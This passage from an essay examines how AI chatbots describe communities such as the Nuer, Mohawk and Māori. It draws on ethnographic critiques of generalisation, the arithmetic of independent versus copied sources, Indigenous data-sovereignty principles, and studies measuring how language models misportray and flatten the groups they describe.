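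An example from Birth's own fieldwork in Trinidad shows what an unattributed generalisation can lose. He asked a man he calls Raj about the saying "Any time is Trinidad time". Raj said it was a recent phenomenon. Long ago, he said, a labourer due at seven had to be there by ten to seven or lose the day's work, and it was younger people who now took advantage of the saying. He had once sent a women's group home because too many of them were late, and he said they were all there by a quarter to five the following week. A model that turned the saying into the claim that Trinidadians are relaxed about punctuality would attribute to Raj an attitude he was complaining about.

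Birth also warns that dates and histories come from particular people and places. The academic history he had read before meeting another man, Robert, was mostly about sugar plantations and ethnic politics. Robert lived where cocoa was the main crop and knew a different past. A scholar who places people in the academic chronology may replace their own. A model can still include "in the 1930s", but the Nuer may divide up their history differently.

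Naming the ethnographer doesn't prevent generalisation, because "Evans-Pritchard wrote that the Nuer think" still attributes the same thought to all Nuer. The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod, who had worked for years in an Awlad 'Ali Bedouin community in Egypt, objected to generalisation itself in *Writing Against Culture* (1991). She argued that when ethnographers generalise from the experiences and conversations of particular people, they play down doubts, quarrels, conflicting interests and changing circumstances. The group then looks more uniform than it is, an error known as flattening, and also more coherent and timeless. She also considered generalisation a language of power, because it belongs to professionals who appear to stand outside what they describe.

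When someone died in an accident, people in the Awlad 'Ali community Abu-Lughod studied blamed stupidity, something a relative had done, the evil eye, fate or God's will. The two main ways of talking about death were ritual lament, which she linked with women, and the Islamic language of God's will, which she linked with men. A model that wrote "The Awlad 'Ali attribute death to God's will" would be giving the men's version, and adding Abu-Lughod's name and a date wouldn't correct that.

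Abu-Lughod proposed writing "ethnographies of the particular". Rather than announce that "the Bongo-Bongo are polygynous", her mock example, an ethnographer could describe how one man and his three wives live with the arrangement, including what they remember and argue about. Her book *Writing women's worlds* has chapters with general titles such as "Polygyny" and "Honor and Shame", but it consists of stories. MERIP (1995), a publisher of research on the Middle East, noted in a review that she focused on a few people whose lives were connected.

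A chatbot could partly follow Abu-Lughod's approach, for instance by describing two individuals who disagreed instead of presenting a whole people as agreeing. But it can do so only where somebody recorded the disagreement, and a user who asks how common polygyny is needs a figure rather than an account of one family. Abu-Lughod herself hoped that such writing would complement other kinds of anthropology without replacing them.

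Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, made a more general argument about objectivity, attacking the "god trick" of seeing everything from nowhere. One of her examples was a National Geographic Society book whose pictures of the outer planets let readers feel present at a discovery, although the "snapshots" had been heavily processed from digital signals sent across space. Haraway wanted faithful accounts of a real world, and she didn't conclude that such pictures are false or that one account is as good as another. She thought faithful accounts had to come from people who admit that they see from somewhere in particular and are answerable for it. She rejected any story that "loses track of its mediations just where someone might be held responsible".

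The chatbot's sentence about Nuer sacrifice is a story of that kind. A Nuer reader who thinks it is wrong can't tell which book to argue with. Attribution would solve that problem, but it wouldn't explain why the answer drew on Evans-Pritchard instead of a Nuer writer. It also wouldn't reveal the model's own standpoint, to the extent that it has one.

### Three reports or one

The most practical argument for attribution is arithmetical. Suppose a reader begins at even odds on some claim about Nuer marriage and finds three texts that make it. Each report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If three observers worked independently, the reader can multiply:

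*1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98 per cent*

If one observer made the report and the other two writers copied it, the copies add nothing:

*1 × 4 = 4 to 1, or 80 per cent*

The claim will be false about once in 65 times in the first case and once in five in the second. But both readers see three texts that make the same claim, so they can't tell which case they are in. Neither can a model that can't trace which of its sources drew on the others.

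Such a model could allow for both possibilities, but it shouldn't simply average the 80 per cent confidence that copying would justify and the 98 per cent that independence would. Suppose an observer reports the claim 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false, and copying is as likely as independence. If the claim is true, it will appear in all three texts 51.2 per cent of the time with independent observers and 80 per cent of the time with copying, which averages 65.6 per cent. If it is false, the figures are 0.8 and 20 per cent, which average 10.4. The odds are therefore 65.6 to 10.4, and the model should be about 86 per cent confident. This is closer to 80 than to 98 because a false claim is much more likely to appear in all three texts through copying than through three independent mistakes.

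Two ethnographers' reports may not be fully independent. Both may have relied on the same interpreter, or the second may have read the first one's book before arriving. Together, their reports are then stronger evidence than a single report but weaker than two independent ones.

Attribution lets readers make this kind of adjustment themselves, but only if it goes back to the original report. If an answer cites an encyclopaedia, a textbook and a travel website for a claim that all three took from Evans-Pritchard, the claim appears to have three independent sources, and the reader would be better off with only his name.

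### Finding the right name

A model can attribute a claim properly only if it knows whom to name, and its sources are often vague about this. Clifford points out that Victor Turner, writing about Ndembu ritual, identified the healer Muchona as his principal source in at least one essay but elsewhere called him "a male ritual specialist". The schoolteacher Kashinakaji usually appears as an assistant and translator. A model that relies on Turner will reproduce these choices. Sometimes a model also shouldn't give a name because, as Clifford notes, informants are real people whose names writers may need to change out of tact.

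Clifford's caution about whoever chooses the quotations applies to Evans-Pritchard's man with the cattle, who appears in the book because his phrase illustrates a theory of sacrifice. This caution is a good argument against the idea that a model can let a community speak for itself by quoting its members. It is a weaker argument against attribution, because a reader who knows who chose the quotation can at least make allowances.

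A more serious difficulty is that a model answering from its weights may be unable to identify where it learned something. *OLMoTrace* (2025), by Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, describes a system that may help. It searches trillions of tokens of training text within seconds for passages that match a model's answer word for word. It works on the institute's own models because the institute publishes their training data, but the largest commercial developers do not publish theirs. The system could find an encyclopaedia entry whose wording a model had reproduced, but it would miss a paraphrase. Liu and colleagues also caution against treating a matching document as the cause of the answer.

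In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang and colleagues (2025) estimated which training passages had most influenced a model's factual predictions. They tested the estimates by training the model briefly on those passages and measuring how much more likely the right answer became. Many of the influential passages didn't state the fact at all, and a conventional text search was better at finding passages that did. So the text that led a model to make a claim can differ from the source that reported it. Someone who wants to know about Nuer sacrifice usually needs to know the source, even if a developer investigating an error needs to know which text influenced the model.

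This is a reason to prefer retrieval, but retrieved citations can also be wrong. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that about 30 per cent of the individual statements in medical answers from GPT-4o with web search lacked support in the sources it gave. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent of some 3,000 answers to questions about the news. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so these figures are a poor guide to today's error rates. Neither study covered small communities. There is less to retrieve about them, and fewer readers could notice a mistake.

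A false citation can do more harm than no citation. A reader may multiply the odds that the claim is true by four because of a report that doesn't exist, and a Nuer critic may look for the claim in a book that never contained it.

A model that can't give a full citation can still say what it knows about a claim's source. Who first reported a custom is a factual question, so a model can be calibrated about authorship as well as about the custom. It can say that a claim probably comes from Evans-Pritchard, or only that anthropologists who worked in the area in the 1930s reported it. If it knows less than that, it can say that it doesn't know where the claim came from. Vaguer attributions are less useful but less likely to be wrong.

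### How much attribution an answer can carry

The rewritten passage about sacrifice is 66 words long, up from ten in the original. Sperber conceded that a strictly descriptive account would be cumbersome and would discourage readers. He thought ethnographers were entitled to write freely to convey what it is like to belong to another culture, but he objected when anthropologists used the same sentences as evidence for general theories. He argued that an interpretation used as evidence needs a "descriptive comment" that identifies what the writer is representing and how, much as a legend does for a map.

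Chatbots could make a similar distinction. A novelist who wants a feel for Nuer life in the 1930s may not care which relatives suspected whom of loving meat. But a student comparing ideas of sacrifice across religions needs to know that Evans-Pritchard chose "ransom" as the translation. Otherwise, the student may mistake the resemblance to Christianity for a discovery about Nuer religion.

When a claim concerns belief or meaning, or rests on one observer, it is safer for a model to name the source in the sentence itself. It doesn't need to name anyone to say that the Nuer herd cattle. A model could instead say once, at the start, that most of its answer comes from Evans-Pritchard's work in the 1930s, but people copy single paragraphs, and the copy may leave that statement out. Later writers took sentences from *The Nuer* in this way, without Evans-Pritchard's frank introduction.

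## The view that a community's own accounts should come first

Attribution would let a Nuer reader see that "ransom" was Evans-Pritchard's word, but his account would still fill most of the answer. Some people think a Nuer account should have that place. They usually rely on three claims at once, and it helps to separate them because each would have a model do something different:

- Insiders know more. If members understand their community better than visitors do, a model should give insider sources more weight when it works out what is true.
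- Insiders have a right to define themselves. If so, a model should open with the community's own description and bring in other people's afterwards, even where the outsiders are just as accurate.
- Some knowledge is not for outsiders to pass on. Many communities have restricted knowledge, which their own rules allow only some people to hold or share. A model that respects those rules should withhold such knowledge and refer the user to the community.

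A historian might trust a Nuer elder over a British officer about a cattle raid and still see no reason for anyone to keep secrets. Giving a community's accounts more weight can also conflict with keeping its secrets, since a model that withholds what elders once told an ethnographer does not give their words more weight.

### What insiders know

The anthropologist Audra Simpson is a Mohawk from Kahnawake, a reserve in southern Quebec. Her paper *On Ethnographic Refusal* (2007) describes a complete mismatch between what scholars had written about her people and what mattered to the people themselves. The Mohawks belong to the Haudenosaunee confederacy, which outsiders call the Iroquois. Lewis Henry Morgan set the pattern for writing about the confederacy with an 1851 book, which he produced with help from a Seneca chief, Ely Parker. Morgan thought Iroquois culture was dying and wanted to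 record what remained. Later specialists concentrated on ritual and procedure. The people Simpson knew cared about ceremony too, but they connected it to nationhood and rights, and they argued constantly about who belonged to the community.

A model trained on that literature could be well calibrated about Iroquois ritual and still give users almost no information about those arguments. A calibration score covers only the questions someone thought to ask, and insiders may know better which questions matter.

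They may also understand remarks that outsiders would misread. Under Canada's Indian Act, an Indian woman who married a man without Indian status lost her own, while a white woman who married an Indian man gained it. In the 1980s, Canada reinstated many of these women and their children through Bill C-31. Around the same time, Kahnawake's elected government devised a code that required members to have 50 per cent Indian blood. Simpson interviewed a man who had lived there all his life but was not on the membership list. When she asked about Bill C-31, he kept telling her that no one seemed to know anything about it.

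A stranger reading the transcript might conclude that people in Kahnawake are poorly informed about the law. But Simpson knew the man's situation, and he knew that she knew, so she took him to mean "let's just not get into this". She says everybody in Kahnawake knows about the subject and talks about it all the time. A language model trained on the transcript might draw the same conclusion as the stranger unless it was also trained on Simpson's explanation.

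This is good evidence that insiders sometimes know more, but it doesn't require a special rule. If members' reports are more reliable on some question, a calibrated model will already give them more weight. Deference goes further by giving sources more weight simply because they come from insiders, which would be a mistake on some questions. Simpson herself learned from government archives how far back Kahnawake's worries about outsiders went. The records include a threatening letter that residents sent in 1878 to white and "half breed" neighbours.

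Philosophers have a narrower version of the claim, which Matthews (2022) explains in *Situated Knowledge and Speaking For*. On this view, whether someone can know what an experience is like depends partly on their social identity. Matthews, who is adopted and ethnically Vietnamese, knows what it is like to grow up with parents who don't look like her. Other people can learn facts about adoption without knowing that. A model should therefore rely on community members, and name them, when a user asks how something feels. The view gives a model much less reason to prefer a member's estimate of how many cattle there are.

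### Who gets to describe whom

Someone who believes in a right to self-definition can accept that an outsider may be more accurate. Simpson's discussion of Captain Cook, which draws on the Aboriginal scholar Aileen Moreton-Robinson, helps explain why such a right might matter. Cook claimed that the people he met in what is now Australia had no form of land tenure. Colonists treated the continent as *terra nullius*, land belonging to no one, and Australia's High Court rejected that doctrine only in 1992. Valuing accuracy would not have been enough to protect Aboriginal people, because they knew all along that Cook's claim was false, but nobody with the power to decide treated what they said as evidence.

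Linda Tuhiwai Smith, a Māori scholar, made a similar complaint about research in *Decolonizing Methodologies* (1999). She called "research" one of "the dirtiest words in the indigenous world's vocabulary". Much of the book is about research that Indigenous people could run themselves, and she wanted them to ask of any project whose research it is, who owns it, whose interests it serves, who framed the questions and who will write it up. A chatbot's answer about Māori could be accurate in every detail and still come from a project in which Māori had no say.

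The philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike the speaker or less privileged. Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, had written first-person stories in the voices of Indigenous women. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Indigenous writers asked her to "move over". As Alcoff tells it, they thought her work took power away from Indigenous writers, though they never questioned her intentions. Cameron agreed.

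*Consultation, Consent, and the Silencing of Indigenous Communities* calls a speaker "usurped" when someone else takes up her opportunity to speak, which is part of this complaint. A chatbot that writes a monologue in the voice of a Cree grandmother on request does much the same thing Cameron did, and it can do so for thousands of users a day. It may take some readers from Cree writers, though it doesn't stop them from publishing.

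Alcoff doubts that anyone can separate speaking about a people, as most chatbot answers do, from speaking for them. Describing people's situation often means stating their needs and goals on their behalf, and the description can affect them even if they never hear it, because others act on it. The nurse who asks a chatbot what a Nuer patient can eat will act on the answer, whether or not the patient ever hears it.

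Alcoff, who is half white and half Panamanian mestiza, questions whether speaking only for one's own groups would solve the problem. She asks how anyone would draw the boundaries, and whether a white woman can speak for all women. The rule would also prevent a language model from saying anything about any group, including Americans.

### Why silence is not enough

Alcoff also describes a well-known theorist who came to her university to lecture on the political problems of postmodernism. He announced that as a white man he couldn't speak for the feminist and postcolonial perspectives involved, and gave a talk about architecture instead. His audience, which included many white women and members of oppressed minorities, was disappointed.

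She thinks such a retreat protects the speaker more than anyone else. As Matthews explains the argument, people who fall silent avoid responsibility for their effects on others but still affect them, because silence leaves the dominant account unchallenged. Speaking only about one's own experience doesn't help either, because a woman who describes what being a feminist is like for her also gives other people a picture of what a feminist can be.

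Alcoff's argument that silence leaves the dominant account unchallenged works best for a speaker who would have challenged it. If a model would only have repeated Evans-Pritchard, answering would not have challenged him either. The user may then read Evans-Pritchard elsewhere, perhaps with his introduction. So the argument gives a model reason to answer when its answer would be better than what the user is likely to find next. This will often be the case for a large people with many published writers, and less often for a small one.

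Alcoff rejected silence, but she didn't think people were free to speak for others however they liked. She wanted speakers to ask themselves four questions, which raise different problems for a chatbot.

1. Why do I want to speak? She thought academics in particular should often resist the urge. A chatbot answers because developers trained it to be helpful, so the question is really one for them.
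2. How do my position and context affect what I am saying? Matthews adds that speakers should flag what their position keeps them from knowing. A model can do this by telling users that most of its sources are outsiders, provided that it can tell.
3. To whom am I accountable? Since a Nuer reader's correction ordinarily ends with the conversation, only the developer can offer a lasting one.
4. What will my words do? A speaker has to consider who will hear them and how they will act. Developers can study this, but a model seldom learns what a user did with an answer.

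Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak, a literary theorist, raised a different difficulty in her essay "Can the Subaltern Speak?" (1988). The subaltern are people so far from power that those who hold it cannot hear what they say. Morris (2010), in a volume of responses with the same title, summarises Spivak's example of Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman in the movement for Indian independence. Bhaduri had agreed to carry out a political assassination, could not go through with it, and took her own life in 1926. She was menstruating at the time, which ruled out an illegitimate pregnancy, the reason people would otherwise have assumed, but they still tended to put her death down to an unhappy romance.

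Spivak also discussed the burning of widows in colonial India. She summed up the British justification for banning it as "White men are saving brown women from brown men". Defenders of the practice replied that the women had wanted to die. Neither side was reporting what widows had said. A model that put "the community's own account" first in that dispute could easily have led with the men's defence of the custom. (The philosopher Taiwo makes a related objection to deference, which he thinks serves elites.)

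Morris considers it a misreading to treat the subaltern's silence as a gap in the record that more documents would fill. Spivak supported recovering documents, but she thought whether anyone could understand them was a separate question. For example, the transcript records the words of the man in Kahnawake, but a reader who took them literally would still misunderstand him.

### What the community would rather not say

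Simpson did not press the man for long, and she tells her readers that she won't go into his predicament or her own. She calls this ethnographic refusal, which involves weighing "what you need to know and what I refuse to write in". She stopped where publishing would cause someone harm or extreme discomfort. She also stopped where an account would do nothing for the sovereignty of people in Kahnawake, or would damage the ability to represent themselves that they had built up over the previous century.

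All of this was the kind of thing neighbours know about one another, and none of it was sacred. A model that withheld only information about ceremonies and holy places would therefore fail to protect much of what a community may want to keep to itself.

Simpson acknowledges that some liberals find such limits dangerous because they seem to violate shared standards of justice and truth. She replies that Canadian law had sorted Mohawks into people with status and people without it, and anything she wrote about who belonged would enter that dispute. This is a strong reason not to publish an individual's case, but a weaker reason to keep quiet about a rule, because the people whom the rule excludes may want outsiders to know about it. The man told Simpson that not being able to run for the council was unfair, and that he would like to know a bit more about the law.

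In *R Words*, Tuck and Yang take up Simpson's idea of refusal and argue that research already has limits, which refusal only makes visible. They object to social scientists who act as "voicebox, ventriloquist, interpreter of subaltern voice". The same objection could be made to a chatbot that speaks for a people as "we".

Indigenous organisations have turned some of these concerns into rules for people who hold data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance released the CARE principles in 2019, partly in response to the open-data movement, which encourages researchers to make data easy to find and reuse. The letters stand for four requirements:

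- Collective benefit: Indigenous communities should gain from the use of the data.
- Authority to control: Indigenous peoples should govern how others use it.
- Responsibility: anyone working with it should show how the work supports self-determination.
- Ethics: the rights and wellbeing of Indigenous peoples should be the main concern from collection to reuse.

The principles cover data about Indigenous peoples as well as data from them, so Morgan's book falls within their scope. A developer could apply them when negotiating for an archive. Applying them after training is much harder, because a developer can't simply remove one book from a model's weights. The principles also leave open what a model should say when a user asks about something it has already learned.

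Australia's protocols on Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) come closer to answering that. ICIP includes stories, songs, designs, languages and knowledge that belong to a community as a whole. Creative Australia, the national arts agency, publishes a guide for artists by the law firm of Terri Janke, an Indigenous lawyer. Under the guide, artists should consult and get consent, respect secrecy, share benefits and credit the Indigenous custodians. By contrast, the claim about sacrifice in the last section was attributed to the anthropologist.

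The protocols are not law. EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists' Control* (2026) reports that Australia does not recognise ICIP as a legal right, though existing laws protect parts of it. In 1976, for example, a Northern Territory court stopped the sale of Charles Mountford's *Nomads of the Australian Desert* there because it contained information given in confidence. Pitjantjatjara men had told Mountford, an anthropologist, about sites and ceremonies in 1940, and he published what they said decades later. Their law forbade sharing some of it with women, children and uninitiated men, and members of the Pitjantjatjara Council asked the court for the injunction.

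The men were worried about readers in their own community, some of whom may not be entitled to know the secrets in Mountford's book. A chatbot trained on the book could repeat those secrets to a Pitjantjatjara teenager, and it would have no way to check who was asking.

### What Indigenous critics said in 2026

Indigenous critics of AI disagree about what is wrong with it, or at least what is most wrong. Michael Sherbert, a researcher at Queen's University in Ontario and a member of the Algonquins of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation, is mainly concerned about errors. In *Safe Mode* (2026), an article in the northern Canadian magazine *Up Here*, he points out that models are more likely to cite colonial accounts because communities often pass on knowledge orally. He also worries that a chatbot asked for an Algonquin story might tell a similar Cree one without mentioning the difference.

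Better data could in principle fix Sherbert's example, but it would not satisfy Amber Craig, a Māori technologist. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports a workshop in which Craig compared collecting data to surveying and taking Māori land. Craig warned that foreign companies would sell Māori knowledge and genealogies back to Māori. More accurate answers would, if anything, make selling them more profitable.

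In *AI poses threat to Indigenous culture, knowledge, creativity* (2026), Niigaan Sinclair calls AI "basically theft" because it uses people's ideas and creations without their permission. In Pursuit's *AI is distorting archaeology and flattening Indigenous Knowledge* (2026), University of Melbourne researchers Michelle Richards, Michael-Shawn Fletcher and Anthony Romano also object to the unauthorised use of Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property, and they are concerned about accuracy. They open with an AI-generated picture of giant stone heads in a red desert. It appeared near the top of Google's image results for Australian cultural heritage, although no such heads exist in Australia.

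Hughes (2026), in *AI threat goes beyond just misuse of data*, reports that tribes in the United States are developing policies against the misuse of cultural and private data, mostly on intellectual property and privacy. In September, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab brought Indigenous leaders together with companies and researchers in New York. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), the meeting led to a proposal for "data commons", which would let communities set the conditions for using their linguistic and cultural data. The participants wanted Indigenous peoples to take part in decisions from the earliest stages of design, which goes well beyond adding their languages to existing models.

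Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, had been working this way for years. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading phrases aloud, and about 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build software that transcribes the Māori language. It declined to sell the recordings to outside companies, and it wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, under which the benefits of using the data should go back to the people it came from. In *Big Tech Colon-AI-lism* (2026), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Te Hiku Media's chief technology officer, Keoni Mahelona, who is Native Hawaiian, discussed what goes wrong when large companies bring their own solutions to Indigenous languages.

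The First Nation of Na-Cho Nyäk Dun in the Yukon has six fluent speakers left of its dialect of Northern Tutchone. According to Up Here, the First Nation's language project shows holograms of Elders telling stories and will use AI to suggest words for things the language has no name for. Elders will check each suggestion. Nunavut's government instead worked with Microsoft to add Inuktitut and Inuinnaqtun to the company's translation app. Inuktitut speakers checked the results, and the app made communication easier in clinics and workplaces. But some Northerners working in AI regretted that the government had handed its data to a large technology company.

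These projects show that a community can use AI without giving up control. But they are mostly for the community's own members, and a student in Ohio who wants to know about the Northern Tutchone will probably still ask a general chatbot.

### When the missing sources are off limits

Sherbert's and Craig's complaints create a dilemma for that chatbot's developer. The best way to stop a model from confusing Algonquin and Cree stories would be to give it more Algonquin stories, but the people who have them may not want the model to use them. Taking the stories anyway would improve the model's answers, but the community would lose control of its stories. Without them, the model may keep presenting Cree stories as Algonquin.

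Respecting a refusal can make a model's sources even more lopsided. Suppose developers have 100 documents about a people, ten of them by members. If the community withdraws five of those, the insider share falls from 10 per cent to about 5. The 90 documents by outsiders remain, and nobody needs permission to copy a book from 1851. A developer that consistently honoured refusals and did nothing else could produce a model that described the people more as Morgan did.

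The model could admit that it doesn't know any Algonquin stories well enough to tell one. That avoids both the theft and the error. As with the lecturer's switch to architecture, users who want a story will look elsewhere, but at least the model won't have added a wrong one.

Defenders of insider-first answers rightly reply that communities publish plenty about themselves. A model can use a nation's website, a member's book or a museum label that elders approved without using restricted knowledge. If a user asks who counts as a member of Kahnawake, a model relying on older sources might state that the rule is 50 per cent Indian blood. Simpson reported in 2007 that the community had replaced that code with one based on lineage, which a board of elders applied. The model could check the community's current published rules, lead with them, mention that residents have long argued about membership,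 and avoid discussing individual families. That answer would be more accurate and more respectful, and it would disclose nothing that Simpson withheld.

The reply works less well for communities that have published little. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe (2025)* argues that AI systematically leaves out communities with strong oral traditions and many speakers because nobody has digitised their language. A developer could pay such a community to write or record new material on the community's terms, but the community may say no.

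A community that publishes something also hasn't agreed to every use of it. A First Nation may put recordings online so that its own children can learn from them. Craig's objection applies to public material as much as to private, and the Melbourne researchers ask what people give up by sharing knowledge openly if AI then appropriates it. Retrieval partly answers this objection, because at least some readers will follow a link back to the nation's page. But retrieval doesn't provide the collective benefit that CARE calls for unless the developer gives the community something in return.

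Public text may also contain restricted knowledge, as Mountford's book did. Some communities mark such material with labels from Local Contexts, an organisation that works with Indigenous communities. The labels can be attached to items in archives, and include ones for material that is sacred, restricted to women or suitable only in certain seasons. A model could follow the label on an item it retrieves, but a model trained on an unlabelled copy of a story about a ceremony would have no indication that the story was restricted.

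Where a community has published descriptions of itself, a model can soundly lead with them, but they don't show which of the other things it has read should be withheld. To find that out, a developer would need to ask communities, or at least follow the labels and court orders they have already obtained. When a model withholds something, it should say that the community restricts the knowledge instead of pretending not to know it, unless the community wants even the restriction kept private.

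It should then refer the user to a useful source. A review in Allegra Laboratory of Simpson's later book, *Mohawk Interruptus*, argued that her refusals did not leave the book incomplete, because readers have a responsibility to go and learn from more Indigenous people. That is reasonable advice for readers of an academic book, but a popular chatbot that sent every curious user to Na-Cho Nyäk Dun's six fluent speakers would soon overwhelm them. It should instead send users to whatever the First Nation has already made for the public.

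## Do models describe communities as outsiders do?

People who want a community's own accounts to come first usually assume that a model will otherwise repeat what outsiders think. This is reasonable, since outsiders wrote much of the text models train on, but models also train on a great deal that people have written about themselves. Researchers have tested the assumption by comparing what models write about a group with what its members write, and by asking members to mark a model's mistakes.

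### A test with 3,200 people

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) looked for misportrayal, their term for describing a group as outsiders imagine it when its members describe themselves differently. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, in July and August 2023. Developers have long since replaced all four, so the results are dated, but the study's design is still instructive.

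The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities, such as Black women, Baby Boomers, non-binary people and people with impaired vision. For each identity, they collected 100 answers from members speaking for themselves and 100 from non-members imitating a member. They also collected 100 from each model, which they told to speak from the perspective of such a person living in America. The questions were about what it is like to be that sort of person in American society today, opinions on political topics such as immigration, and whether a message was offensive.

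Wang and colleagues then checked whether the model's answers were closer to the members' or to the imitators'. There is no standard way to measure how similar two pieces of free text are, so they used six measures. Two counted shared words, two compared numerical representations of meaning, and two compared ratings on a five-point scale. With four models, that made 24 comparisons for each question. The table shows in how many of these the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

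| Identity given to the model | Life in America (out of 24) | Political opinions (out of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, models also misportrayed women (26 of 48) and Generation Z (27 of 48). On offensive messages there was no such effect, because identity made little difference to the answers. The results are therefore mixed, and the counts are weaker evidence than they appear because the six measures use the same 100 answers and so are not independent tests.

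Some of the answers were clearly odd even without statistical analysis. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 explained that such a person could not fully see the crowds at the border. A sighted person trying to imagine blindness might say that, but a blind person would more likely discuss immigration policy, such as asylum law.

Wang and colleagues connect this with the history of speaking for others, which Alcoff examined. Researchers have studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people rather than asking blind people. Relatives and carers of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment when autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma.

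The study's design is an imperfect guide to how chatbots describe communities because the models had to play members of a group. The imitators were also playing a part, while the members answered as themselves, so some of the resemblance between models and imitators may come from the role-playing. A user who asks what the Nuer think is asking a model to speak about them, and a model could do that better or worse than it plays a Nuer herdsman.

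### Why a model might sound like an outsider

Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to text being separated from information about who wrote it. A woman writing about tax seldom mentions that she is a woman. When the phrase "a blind person" appears, the writer is often someone else discussing blind people. A model therefore learns what to associate with a group's label from outsiders' writing at least as much as from members' own. For the same reason, a model cannot tell a missionary's sentence from a community member's.

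This explanation, which Wang and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, would account for the surprising result about White people. White Americans rarely remark on their own race because they tend to treat it as the norm, so the people who do write about whiteness may often be non-White. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision are in a similar position because others discuss them so much. If the hypothesis is right, a group's portrayal depends mainly on who uses its name in writing, and a powerful group can be misportrayed as well as a powerless one. Discouragingly, it would also mean that models describe the Nuer as outsiders do, since the Nuer have little reason to write "the Nuer think" to one another, whereas an ethnographer may write it often.

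As a remedy, they also tried replacing labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, using two names each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. People often sign what they write, so a name may lead a model to draw on text by a group's members rather than text about them. Answers for the Black names usually moved closer to what Black participants had written, though not all the way, and Llama-2's answers for Black men were an exception. The White names helped less.

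This remedy has limits. A model can't infer from a name that someone is blind, and a Nuer name will help only if people with such names have written enough of the training text. The remedy also makes the impersonation more convincing, which would be unlikely to satisfy the Indigenous writers who asked Anne Cameron to move over. For a chatbot that describes communities, it seems more useful to apply the idea to retrieval and look for documents with a community member's name on them.

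All four models also gave less varied answers than people did, on every question and by nearly every measure. A hundred answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five points on the rating scale. When asked about being non-binary, the models often made the same complaint, that people ignore one's pronouns, while one human participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter "a bit complicated". Wang and colleagues tried raising GPT-4's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, but the answers turned into nonsense before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

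Wang and colleagues blame flattening on training that rewards a model for producing the likelier text. The measurements are convincing, but this explanation is incomplete. In the main stage of training, a model pays a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to whatever came next in the text. Suppose 70 per cent of a group's members write one thing and 30 per cent write another, and the model gives the majority answer a probability of *p*:

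*average penalty = −(0.7 × ln p + 0.3 × ln(1 − p))*

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.61, when *p* is 0.7. It rises to about 1.39 if the model gives the majority answer a probability of 0.99. So this stage of training rewards a model for matching the mixture of opinions, including the minority's.

Something else must be causing part of the flattening. The training text may already be flat, as it would be if outsiders had written most of it. Developers also train models further to give answers that people rate highly, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this narrowed the GPT models' answers. Caution about sensitive subjects can't be the only cause, because Wizard Vicuna's answers were also flatter than people's, even though its makers had removed moralising answers from its training examples.

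The right fix depends on the cause, since more varied text would help with the first problem and different later training with the second. Wang and colleagues expected newer models to keep both faults as long as developers trained them in the same way. Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue more generally in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) that corrections made after the main training tend to leave the underlying biases in place.

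### Stories about India

A later study, *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), had six newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 540 stories set in Indian cities, towns and villages. Then 108 people from 71 regions each marked the mistakes in five stories set in a place they knew well. They found misrepresentations in 88 per cent of the stories, with an average of 5.4 per story.

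That figure covers much more than misportrayal. In an earlier round, 24 people had commented on stories by GPT-4, and Bhagat and colleagues sorted their complaints into seven categories:

- Cultural inaccuracies, such as a wedding guest wearing jewellery that only the bride and groom wear.
- Unlikely scenarios, such as the streets of Pune decorated for one person's wedding.
- Clichés.
- Oversimplifications, such as calling the floor art at a Kolkata wedding "rangoli" when the local word is "alpana".
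- Factual errors, such as a desert at the edge of Jodhpur.
- Linguistic errors, including misspelt names and misused words for relatives.
- Logical errors, such as a priest called Father Thomas at a temple.

A story with one spelling mistake counts towards the 88 per cent. Errors in the Indian-language stories were mostly linguistic, and the English stories averaged only 0.8 cultural inaccuracies each. The prompts may also have encouraged clichés such as the jasmine, which a human writer given the same prompts might have used too. One prompt was about a tourist whom a family welcomes into its way of life, and another was about a teenager who feels cut off from their cultural roots.

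Clichés come closest to what Wang and colleagues measured. One GPT-4 story called filter coffee a staple of every South Indian household, and a reader replied that many people there prefer tea. Another reader couldn't see why a story kept returning to the smell of jasmine. A third said, "I would say the writer is not from India." The stories were built from what a place is known for elsewhere, much as Codrington's newcomer saw the idols he expected. A fact-checker might let the coffee detail pass, since South Indians do drink filter coffee.

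Of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro included the most culturally specific details, about 87 per story, and got 4.5 per cent of them wrong. Llama 3.3 made the fewest errors per story, but it also included the fewest such details, about 46, so counting errors favours vague models. Aya, which its developers designed to be multilingual and multicultural, made the most errors, 7.8 per story.

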